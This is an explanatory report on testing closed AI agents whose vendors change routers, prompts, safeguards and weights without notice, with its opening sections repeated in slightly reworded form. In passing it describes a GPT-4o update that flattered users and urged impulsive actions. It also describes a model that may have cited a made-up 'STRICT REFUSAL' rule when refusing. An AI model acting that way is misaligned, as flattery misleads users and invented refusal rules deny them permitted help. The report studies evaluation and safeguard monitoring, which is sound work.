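# Independent evaluation of closed commercial AI agents that update silently

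## What is being tested when the product is a closed AI agent?

A commercial AI agent is a product that joins an AI model to software that lets the model take actions over many steps, such as browsing websites, running code, editing files or sending messages. Examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude Code and Perplexity's Comet browser. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report that the more than 40 experts who met at the Brookings Institution in Washington in October 2025 did not reach a consensus on a tighter definition. Tabassi and colleagues suggest treating agency as a matter of degree and asking what a given system can do.

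Most of these products are closed. The vendor runs the model on its own servers and lets customers use it through an interface, but doesn't release the weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds). In an independent evaluation, someone other than the vendor tests the product for safety, reliability or competence and reaches their own conclusion. Evaluators can't keep a copy of the closed agent they tested, and the vendor can change it at any time without changing the product's name.

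### One request, from instruction to result

Suppose a customer asks an agent to look up three suppliers' prices and put them in a spreadsheet.

That sentence reaches the model along with other text added by the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and limits (sometimes called a scaffold). The harness adds descriptions of the available tools, perhaps notes from earlier sessions, and the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the vendor. Customers mostly cannot read the system prompt. Anthropic is more open than it has to be, but according to its *System prompts*, it publishes only one version for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search on, which a price comparison needs, use versions that the company does not publish.

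The request may then pass through a router, which selects the model or configuration that handles it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, the name covered several models, some quick and some slower and more deliberate, and a router switched between them behind the scenes (Fortune, 2025). The choice can depend on the content of the conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described using particular models for conversations that showed signs of acute distress.

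The account can also affect which model answers. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access* lists suspicious activity, such as logins from unknown locations, as a possible reason for a temporary downgrade. In a thread on the company's forum, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), users complained that a weaker model was answering under a stronger model's name. Nobody has confirmed this, but an apparent staff member acknowledged in a reply that OpenAI may limit access "based on account activity" and declined to describe the checks. An evaluator who sends thousands of strange prompts from a new account has some reason to worry about a downgrade.

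The model's first output is usually a tool call, a structured request such as "open this page", rather than an answer. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, which produces another tool call. This loop can repeat dozens of times before the agent produces the spreadsheet. The vendor also sets the default amount of reasoning the model does along the way.

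Safeguard filters monitor the agent as it works. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes automated classifiers that check every request and everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results. If the cybersecurity classifier flags a request to Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, the older and less capable Opus 4.8 may answer instead, and it stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The apps show a notice when this happens. Still, the wrong text on a supplier's web page could change which model finishes the spreadsheet, even if the customer typed nothing suspect. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Changelog* instead describes monitoring that runs alongside the agent's work and can stop a conversation for review.

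| Part | What an outsider can see | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | All of it | The user |
| Hidden instructions | Whatever the vendor publishes | The vendor alone |
| Harness | The code, for a minority of products; otherwise only its effects | The vendor alone |
| Router | At best, a label naming the model that answered | The vendor alone |
| Model weights | A name | The vendor, or the company that supplies the model |
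| Safeguard filters | At best, a notice or a refusal | The vendor alone |
| Tools and websites | Public pages, plus any log of actions that the product displays | The vendor for its own tools, third parties for their sites |
| Final result | All of it | Nobody directly: it depends on every row above |

### The name and the thing served

All of this, plus the software that runs the model on the vendor's machines, makes up the served system, which is everything that shapes the response a user receives. A vendor can keep one part of it fixed while changing the rest. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises fixed weights for a given model ID, but not a fixed router, fixed safety classifiers or fixed sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next piece of text from the model's probabilities). Updates to these occasionally produce minor differences in behavior, and Anthropic tells developers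 who notice an unexpected change on a stable ID that such an update is the most likely cause.

Vendors use two kinds of model name, with different promises about the weights. A snapshot is a dated model version that the vendor says it will keep fixed until retirement. An alias is a name that the vendor can point to a different version at any time. For example, OpenAI moved its alias `chat-latest` to new versions in August and October 2026. OpenAI also changed its description of the alias. In June it described `chat-latest` as the latest "Instant" model used in ChatGPT, and by August as the latest model available to paying subscribers on certain plans.

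A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. On Anthropic's own API, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in snapshot names between the two releases. If a study reports only the name `claude-sonnet-4-5`, readers cannot tell which version it tested.

A silent update is a change to the served system that the vendor does not tell users about and that leaves the product or model name the same. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in two GPT-6 models. The names stayed the same, but the update was not silent because OpenAI announced it and recommended that customers who rely on images rerun their evaluations. The fix still made earlier image test results as outdated as a silent update would have.

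### Why a result for the model need not hold for the agent

Researchers mostly prefer to test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's own program send requests to the vendor. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit that compared chat interfaces with APIs, explains that API experiments are cheaper, easier to scale, and avoid noise that the chat interface might introduce. For consumers, however, some of that noise is part of the product they use.

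Anthropic does not apply updates of its apps' system prompt to the API. Its automatic switch to a weaker model after a safety flag is on by default in the apps, including Claude Code, but off on the API until the developer sets it up. A tester who sends a borderline security request through the API may therefore get a stopped response, while a Claude Code user would get an answer from Opus 4.8. As a result, a refusal rate measured on the API may differ from the rate app customers experience. The available models can also differ. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but made no change to the API.

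In spring 2026, after users had complained for weeks that Claude Code was getting worse, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product layer. These were a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and an added line in the system prompt that told the model to be brief. The added line alone lowered results on one of the company's coding evaluations by 3%. Anthropic reported that the API "was not impacted", so anyone testing the same models through the API in those weeks, with their own settings, would not have detected these problems.

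Nobody has established how large the gap usually is for agents, and the research so far concerns chatbots. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. It cites earlier work in which identical prompts drew different responses from bare API calls and from real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions, because the chatbots personalize. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which deals with health questions, notes that researchers can reproduce only part of a chatbot's configuration through the API because the vendor does not document all of it. An agent has more layers than a chatbot and runs through them many times per task, so there is little reason to expect the gap to be smaller.

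Vendors have begun to offer the harness, as well as the model, through their APIs. In September 2026 OpenAI released an Agents API in which developers build on Codex, its coding agent, and OpenAI runs the harness. Testing through this API comes closer to testing a product than testing a bare model does. However, evaluators lose some of the control that made API testing attractive, because OpenAI can revise the harness as well as the model.

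API tests are still useful evidence of what an agent can do. If a model can write a working exploit through the API, the ability is in the weights, and an agent built on the same weights may well have it. Refusals, reliability and resistance to attack depend far more on the layers around the model. Tabassi and colleagues note that agentic systems that do well on model-level safety benchmarks often fail under adversarial testing, and they treat the harness, tools, interfaces and environment as security layers alongside the model. That is a workshop's judgment, with no failure rate given, but it is consistent with how agents are built.

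### Who tests, and what independence adds

The vendor tests its own agent and can see everything listed in the table. It also picks the tests and decides which results to publish. A business that buys an agent may run acceptance tests before switching it on, for example to check that it can handle the firm's own invoices. Those results apply to one configuration, and the firm normally keeps them private.

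Outside evaluators are either uninvited or invited. An uninvited evaluator has no agreement with the vendor, uses the product through ordinary customer access, and chooses what to test. With this black-box access, the evaluator can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the weights, hidden instructions or logs. An invited evaluator tests under an agreement that the vendor helped write, and may see far more. Invited evaluators with the most access are embedded evaluators, who work with the vendor's internal systems and staff.

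Independence depends partly on the evaluator's motives. A vendor has commercial reasons not to look for certain faults, or not to publish them, and readers of its report cannot tell whether those reasons affected what it tested or reported. An invited evaluator who needs the vendor's goodwill to get access again has the same problem to a lesser degree.

Even an honest vendor with full access can test the wrong thing. During the Claude Code episode, Anthropic's internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the faults users described. Unrelated internal experiments hid one of the bugs, and the company later resolved to have more of its staff use the exact public version. It credited users who sent in or posted reproducible examples with making the fixes possible. Those users had the product as sold, which Anthropic's own testers partly lacked. But they were customers rather than evaluators,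 so the episode is only indirect evidence for the value of systematic outside testing.

### How much outside testing the public can see

The best count comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which surveys what developers disclose about 30 agents. The team found 95 candidates with AI search tools and applied three sets of criteria as of December 31, 2025. To qualify as agentic, a product had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer, and handle loosely specified tasks. It also had to be significant, as shown by search interest or GitHub stars, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer prominent in AI transparency and safety schemes. Finally, it had to be publicly available, general-purpose, and usable off the shelf. Twelve chat products, five browser agents and thirteen enterprise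 platforms met the criteria.

The team recorded 45 items for each agent, from legal entity and underlying model to approval rules, sandboxing and third-party testing. They used public documents and correspondence with the companies, and ran no tests of their own. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 drew substantive comments.

Staufer and colleagues found no published results from internal safety testing for 25 of the 30 agents. They found no information about third-party testing for 23 and documented it for three (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex), which leaves four in neither group. Only four products had a system card (the vendor's published account of its safety testing) that covered the agent, not just the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nine agents had published capability benchmark scores.

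These counts measure what companies disclose, and a company may test thoroughly without publishing anything. The Index marks "none found" separately from a confirmed "none". The counts are also nearly a year old, and vendors have since replaced most of the models involved. I expect the exact figures have changed, but the structural finding is more likely to still hold.

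## What is being tested when the product is a closed AI agent?

A commercial AI agent is a product that combines an AI model with software that lets the model take actions over many steps, such as browsing websites, running code, editing files or sending messages. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude Code and Perplexity's Comet browser. After a workshop of more than 40 experts at the Brookings Institution in Washington in October 2025, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) reported in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* that there was no consensus on the term's definition. They suggest treating agency as a matter of degree and asking what a given system can do.

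Most of these products are closed. The vendor runs the model on its own servers, keeps the weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model responds) private, and gives customers a text box. In an independent evaluation, someone other than the vendor tests the product for safety, reliability or competence and reaches their own conclusion. A crash-test laboratory can buy a car and keep it, but an evaluator can't keep a copy of a closed agent. The vendor can change the agent at any time without changing the product's name.

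### One request, from instruction to result

Suppose a customer asks an agent to look up three suppliers' prices and put them in a spreadsheet.

Before that sentence reaches the model, the harness adds descriptions of the available tools, perhaps notes from earlier sessions, and the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the vendor. The harness, which some writers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and limits. Customers mostly cannot read the system prompt. Anthropic publishes some of its own, but according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published version for current models covers only some chats with web search turned off. A price comparison needs web search, and chats with web search on use versions that the company does not publish.

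The request may then pass through a router, which chooses the model or configuration to handle it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, the name covered several models, some quick and some slower and more deliberate. A router switched between them behind the scenes (Fortune, 2025). The content of a conversation can affect the choice. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described routing to particular models when a conversation showed signs of acute distress.

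The account used for testing can also affect which model answers. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access* lists suspicious activity, such as logins from unknown locations, as a possible cause of a temporary downgrade. In a thread on the company's forum, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), users complained that a weaker model was answering under a stronger model's name, which nobody has confirmed. What appears to be a staff reply acknowledged that OpenAI may limit access "based on account activity" but declined to describe the checks. An evaluator who sends thousands of strange prompts from a new account therefore has some reason to worry about being downgraded.

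When the model runs, its first output is usually a tool call, a structured request such as "open this page". The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which produces another tool call. This loop can repeat dozens of times before the agent produces the spreadsheet. The vendor also sets how much the model reasons by default.

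Safeguard filters run throughout the agent's loop. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes automated classifiers that check every request and everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results. If the cybersecurity classifier flags a request to Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, the older and less capable Opus 4.8 may answer instead, and it stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The apps show a notice when this happens. If text on a supplier's web page triggers the classifier, a different model could finish the spreadsheet, even though the customer typed nothing suspect. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, by contrast, monitoring runs alongside the agent's work and can stop a conversation for review, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

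| Part | What an outsider can see | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | All of it | The user |
| Hidden instructions | Whatever the vendor publishes | The vendor alone |
| Harness | The code, for a minority of products; otherwise only its effects | The vendor alone |
| Router | At best, a label naming the model that answered | The vendor alone |
| Model weights | A name | The vendor, or the company that supplies the model |
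| Safeguard filters | At best, a notice or a refusal | The vendor alone |
| Tools and websites | Public pages, plus any log of actions that the product displays | The vendor for its own tools, third parties for their sites |
| Final result | All of it | Nobody directly: it depends on every row above |

### The name and the thing served

All of this, plus the software that runs the model on the vendor's machines, makes up the served system, which is everything that shapes the response a user receives. A vendor can keep one part of it fixed while changing others. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises fixed weights for a given model ID, but not a fixed router, fixed safety classifiers or fixed sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next piece of text from the model's probabilities). Updates to these other parts occasionally cause minor differences in behavior, and Anthropic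 tells developers that such an update is the most likely cause of an unexpected change on a stable ID.

A snapshot is a dated model version whose weights the vendor says it will keep fixed until retirement. An alias is a name that the vendor can point to a different version at any time. OpenAI's `chat-latest` is an alias that the company moved to new versions in August and October 2026. In June, OpenAI described it as the latest "Instant" model used in ChatGPT, but by August the company described it as the latest model available to subscribers on certain paid plans.

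A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. On Anthropic's own API, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in snapshot names between the two releases. If a study reports only the name `claude-sonnet-4-5`, readers cannot tell which version was tested.

A silent update is a change to the served system that the vendor makes without telling users or changing the product or model name. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in two GPT-6 models. The names stayed the same, but the update was not silent because OpenAI announced it and recommended that customers who rely on images rerun their evaluations. The fix still made earlier image tests as outdated as a silent update would have.

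### Why a result for the model need not hold for the agent

Researchers often test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's own program send requests to the vendor. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit that compared chat interfaces with APIs, says researchers do this because API experiments are cheaper, easier to scale, and avoid noise that the chat interface might introduce. But some of that noise is part of the product consumers use.

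A company's apps and its API can behave differently. Anthropic's updates to its apps' system prompt do not apply to the API. After a safety flag, its apps, including Claude Code, switch to a weaker model by default, but the API does so only if the developer sets it up. A tester who sends a borderline security request through the API may therefore get a stopped response, while a Claude Code user might get an answer from Opus 4.8. This means a refusal rate measured on the API does not show how often app users are refused. The available models can also differ. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left the API unchanged.

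In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and an added line in the system prompt that told the model to be brief. The added line alone lowered scores by 3% on one of the company's evaluations. Anthropic found no effect on the API. Anyone who tested the same models through the API in those weeks, with their own settings, would have found nothing wrong, which was correct for the API but not for Claude Code.

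Nobody seems to have established how large the gap usually is for agents. The direct comparisons concern chatbots. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title and cites earlier work in which identical prompts drew different responses from bare API calls and from real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions, because the chatbots personalize. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which covers health questions, notes that researchers can only partly reproduce a chatbot's configuration through the API, since vendors do not document all of it. An agent has more layers than a chatbot and runs through them many times per task, so there is little reason to expect a smaller gap.

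Vendors have begun to offer parts of their agent products through APIs. In September 2026 OpenAI released an Agents API that lets developers build on the harness of Codex, its coding agent, while OpenAI runs the harness. Testing through this API comes closer to testing a product than testing a bare model does, but evaluators lose some of the control they have with a bare model because OpenAI can revise the harness too.

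API tests still have some value. If a model can write a working exploit through the API, the ability is in the weights, and an agent built on the same weights may well have it. Refusals, reliability and resistance to attack depend far more on the layers around the model. Tabassi and colleagues note that agentic systems that do well on model-level safety benchmarks often fail under adversarial testing, and they count the harness, tools, interfaces and environment as layers of security alongside the model. This is a workshop's judgment and comes without a failure rate, but it is consistent with how agents are built.

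### Who tests, and what independence adds

The vendor tests its own agent and can see nearly every row in the table. It also picks the tests and decides which results to publish. A business that buys an agent may run acceptance tests before switching it on, for example to check that it can handle the firm's invoices. Those results concern one configuration, and the firm normally keeps them private.

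An uninvited outside evaluator uses the product through ordinary customer access, without an agreement with the vendor. This is black-box access, which means the evaluator can send inputs and see outputs but can't see weights, hidden instructions or logs. The evaluator can, however, choose which questions to test. An invited outside evaluator tests under an agreement whose terms the vendor helped write, and may get as much access as an embedded evaluator, who works with the vendor's internal systems and staff.

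An evaluator's independence depends partly on its motives. A vendor has commercial reasons not to look for certain faults, or not to publish them, and readers cannot tell whether those reasons affected its report. An invited evaluator that needs the vendor's goodwill to get access again has the same problem to a lesser degree.

But even an honest vendor with full access can test the wrong thing. During the Claude Code episode, Anthropic's internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the faults users described. Two unrelated experiments made one of the bugs hard to find, and the company later resolved to have more of its staff use the exact public version of the product. It credited users who sent in or posted reproducible examples with making the fixes possible. These users had the product as sold, which Anthropic's own testers partly lacked. But they were annoyed customers, so the episode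 is only indirect evidence that systematic outside testing would help.

### How much outside testing the public can see

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys what developers disclose about 30 agents. The team found 95 candidates with AI search tools and applied its criteria as of December 31, 2025. To count as an agent, a product had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer, and handle loosely specified tasks. It also needed enough search interest or GitHub stars, or a developer that was either worth at least $1 billion or prominent in AI transparency and safety schemes. Finally, it had to be publicly available, general-purpose, and usable off the shelf. Twelve chat products, five browser agents and thirteen enterprise platforms met the criteria.

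For each agent, the team recorded 45 items, including the legal entity, underlying model, approval rules, sandboxing and third-party testing. They relied on public information and corrections from developers, and ran no tests of their own. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but made substantive comments on only four of the 30.

Staufer and colleagues found no published results from internal safety testing for 25 of the 30 agents. They found no information about third-party testing for 23, and could document such testing for only three (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex). Only four products (ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a system card, the vendor's published account of its safety testing, that covered the agent as well as the underlying model. Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks.

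These figures count only what companies have disclosed, and a company may test thoroughly and publish nothing. The team marked "none found" separately from a confirmed "none". The counts are also nearly a year old, and the vendors have since released new generations of models, so the exact figures have probably changed.

The industry will be slower to change how it divides the work. Twenty-three of the 30 agents were fully closed, and almost all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which most of the agents' developers do not make. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for instance, run on OpenAI models that the platform selects automatically, and HubSpot's customers configure the rest. If such an agent's behavior changes, the model maker, the agent developer or the customer may have caused it. Staufer and colleagues warn that documenting only the model may falsely reassure regulators and buyers.

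An outsider who tries to fill the gap faces four obstacles. The product may change during the test or soon after it. The results are noisy, since an agent can take a different path each time it attempts the same task, so a single run is weak evidence. Testing can be legally risky, because an uninvited evaluator has to accept the customer terms, which may forbid the test. And evaluators depend on the vendor for access and records. These obstacles also make each other worse. If an agent refuses a dangerous request in March and carries it out in May, the tester has to work out whether the vendor changed something or the difference was due to chance. The tester might be able to tell after another five hundred runs, but those runs might also get the account closed. Checking the vendor's deployment log might take only a minute, but the vendor would have to share it.

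## What do vendors change without notice, and what do they disclose?

Vendors rarely publish their deployment logs, so most of what outsiders know about silent updates comes from changes that went wrong, which vendors explained after users complained, sometimes for weeks. The known cases are a skewed sample, because outsiders would probably never learn of a silent update that improved an agent or made it worse at something few people check. Still, the known cases cover almost every layer of the served system.

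### New weights behind an old name

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o and didn't announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

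This update changed the model's weights through new post-training, in which developers reward an already trained model for the kinds of responses they want. One new reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Before launch, results from automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update.

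By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Anyone who tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT throughout that week therefore tested at least three systems: the old weights, the new weights, and the new weights with an edited prompt. By then, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year. It promised to announce future updates, even subtle ones, and to list their known limitations.

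Researchers had already argued for two years about how to interpret such changes. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions, including ones about math, code and sensitive topics. In the paper's first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

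Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected that a change in behavior is not the same as a loss of capability. The study's prime test used only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so the default guess had changed and neither version could do the task. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and still reported a fall, from 84% to 51%. The objection about code is harder to answer, because the June version put formatting marks around its code and the study counted that as a failure to run without checking whether the code inside was correct.

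Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a change in behavior can hurt users, because a program that expects bare code will fail if the formatting changes. The distinction between behavior and ability often matters less for a safety test. If an agent starts carrying out requests it used to refuse, the change is important even if its abilities are the same.

### One edit to the hidden instructions

In February 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, briefly censored unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, blamed a rogue employee who had told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned either man spreading misinformation. According to the news report *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI reversed the change as soon as users began pointing it out.

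Three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The edit directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic, according to a company statement that VentureBeat reproduced. The Decoder (2025) reported that the bot then made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI described this edit, too, as unauthorized.

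Afterwards xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where outsiders can read each revision. Most vendors disclose less. But a published prompt is evidence of what the bot receives only if the company runs the published text, and an employee who can bypass internal review might also bypass publication.

### Faults in the serving software

Answers can get worse while the weights stay the same. When users complained in April 2024 that Claude 3 had declined since launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model file never changes and that every server runs exactly the same software (quoted in Willison, 2024). Sixteen months later, three faults in the serving software made answers worse even though the weights had not changed.

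The first fault began on August 5, 2025, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers configured for very long inputs. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic's own account of the faults, reports that this initially affected 0.8% of requests. A load balancing change on August 29 misrouted more requests, and the share peaked at 16% on August 31. The routing was "sticky", meaning that a user who reached a wrong server tended to keep reaching it. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

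Two more faults followed on August 25 and 26. One was a wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, which sometimes gave high probability to unsuitable pieces of text, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until September 2, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

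The other fault was a mismatch in numerical precision in the step that picks the next piece of text. Some of Anthropic's software calculated with 16-bit numbers and some with 32-bit numbers, so a shortcut for finding the most likely candidates sometimes returned completely wrong ones. This affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

Anthropic opened a public incident about a month after the first fault began. Its evaluations had not captured what users were describing, and its privacy practices limited engineers' access to user conversations. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs and said it never lowers quality because of demand. Outsiders cannot directly check that claim, although the technical detail in the postmortem makes the explanation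 credible.

The sticky routing would have been especially confusing for evaluators. Two laboratories could have run the same test of Sonnet 4 on August 31 and got different results, each consistent across repeated runs.

Companies also lower precision on purpose, since rounding a model's weights to fewer bits makes it cheaper to run. The clearest evidence concerns hosts, which are companies that serve other developers' models. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined seven hosts and found that only Together AI disclosed the precision at which it served each model. For example, Together AI disclosed that it served OpenAI's openly published gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq did not disclose its format for the same weights. None of the well-documented cases confirms users' frequent suspicion that closed vendors secretly round their own models.

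### A coding agent changes three times in six weeks

The three changes that caused Claude Code's decline in spring 2026 took effect weeks apart, and each affected a different set of sessions. Users therefore reported very different problems, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing these reports from the usual variation in feedback.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface appeared frozen. It explained the change to users in a dialog in the product. But most users kept the new default, and Pro subscribers could not change it in the desktop app, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.

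The March 26 change was meant to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. When a user came back to a session after more than an hour, the harness was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the model lost the record of why it had made its earlier edits. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10. A typical benchmark starts a fresh session and runs without an hour's break, so it would never have triggered this bug.

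On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Only after the complaints did the company run a broader set of tests, which did show a loss, and it removed the line on April 20. An outside evaluator who ran one careful test at the start of March and another at the end of April would have missed all of this.

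### Requests that reach a different model

On the afternoon of February 12, 2026, a paying user of OpenAI's Codex noticed that it had become slower and felt different. The user had selected GPT-5.3-Codex but, after turning on detailed logs, found that the responses carried the name of an older model, `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`. The user posted the log in a forum thread, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026).

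The switch was part of a safeguard. OpenAI reroutes Codex requests that it considers a high cybersecurity risk to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model* (2026). Other users blamed a bug that had flagged people doing nothing suspicious. The log is good evidence of what happened to one account, but not of how many others were affected. OpenAI handles suspicious traffic on its API more openly. Its developer documentation describes a temporary loss of access to certain models, with an error code that identifies the cybersecurity policy as the reason.

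Anthropic went further in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which had a safeguard that made it less effective at helping to develop frontier language models, for example by building the software that trains them. Users were not notified when this safeguard was triggered, although they were for the model's cybersecurity and biology filters. The model's 319-page system card described the safeguard, and Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to the passage after another reader had spotted it.

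Anthropic first defended the safeguard as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. It then apologized, telling Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". In a post quoted by WinBuzzer (2026), the company said flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8, with a notice every time.

The policy was public from the start, though deep in the system card. Users could not tell whether it had affected a particular answer. An evaluator who measured Fable 5's skill at machine learning engineering in those first days might have measured the safeguard's effect instead, with no way to separate the two.

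Even visible fallbacks remain a problem for some kinds of test. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data showing no fallback in more than 95% of Fable sessions, but security researchers will probably trigger fallbacks far more often than ordinary customers do.

Sometimes a tester cannot tell which layer of a service caused a behavior. *The name is not the model* compared two routes to the same model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different hosts. About one in ten refusals on one route, and none on the other, cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in the logged system prompt. Either the model made up the rule or a hidden layer had added it, and a customer cannot find out which.

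### A special version for the test

A vendor can also give testers a different model from the one it releases. In April 2025 an "experimental" chat version of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta had tuned this version to appeal to human voters. When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked 32nd. LMArena tightened its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had submitted a customized version.

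LMArena could compare the version it had tested with the released one because Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models. With a closed agent, nobody outside the company could have been sure which version they were running. Evaluators who test through special access set up by the vendor also can't be sure that they are testing the released version.

### What outsiders can verify from the documentation

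Evaluators use "chain of custody", a term from the handling of court evidence, to mean an unbroken, checkable link between the system someone tested and the system customers are using. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, looked for this link in the public documentation of 13 providers (seven model developers and six hosts). No provider met the full criterion. The documents did not consistently name the version the provider had evaluated, offer an API identifier for the version in service, or explain when a change in behavior would lead to a new evaluation.

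The paper adds four small experiments to show why the missing link matters. One examined safety responses that redirect the user without refusing, which a simple count of refusals would miss. Another compared endpoints (the addresses developers send requests to) for the model DeepSeek V3. The third compared languages within a single deployment, and the fourth repeated its probes for 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. Behavior varied with the type of response, the endpoint, the language and the date. The experiments could not show why, because nothing public tied the served system to a tested version.

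Abraham and Bucknall's more detailed scorecard, from August 2026, compares nine developers that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

| What Abraham and Bucknall looked for | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Public release notes | 8 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| Documentation of a model name that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 |
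| A central list showing which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Release notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to match an API response to the evaluation of that version | 0 |

Developers publish a good deal about safety but seldom say which version it applies to. They record new models and prices much more reliably than changes to the behavior of existing models. Seven of the nine developers run a chatbot as well as an API, and none of those seven discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot is using. One person did the scoring and a co-author then checked the evidence, so a count might shift by one or two, but the overall pattern would not change.

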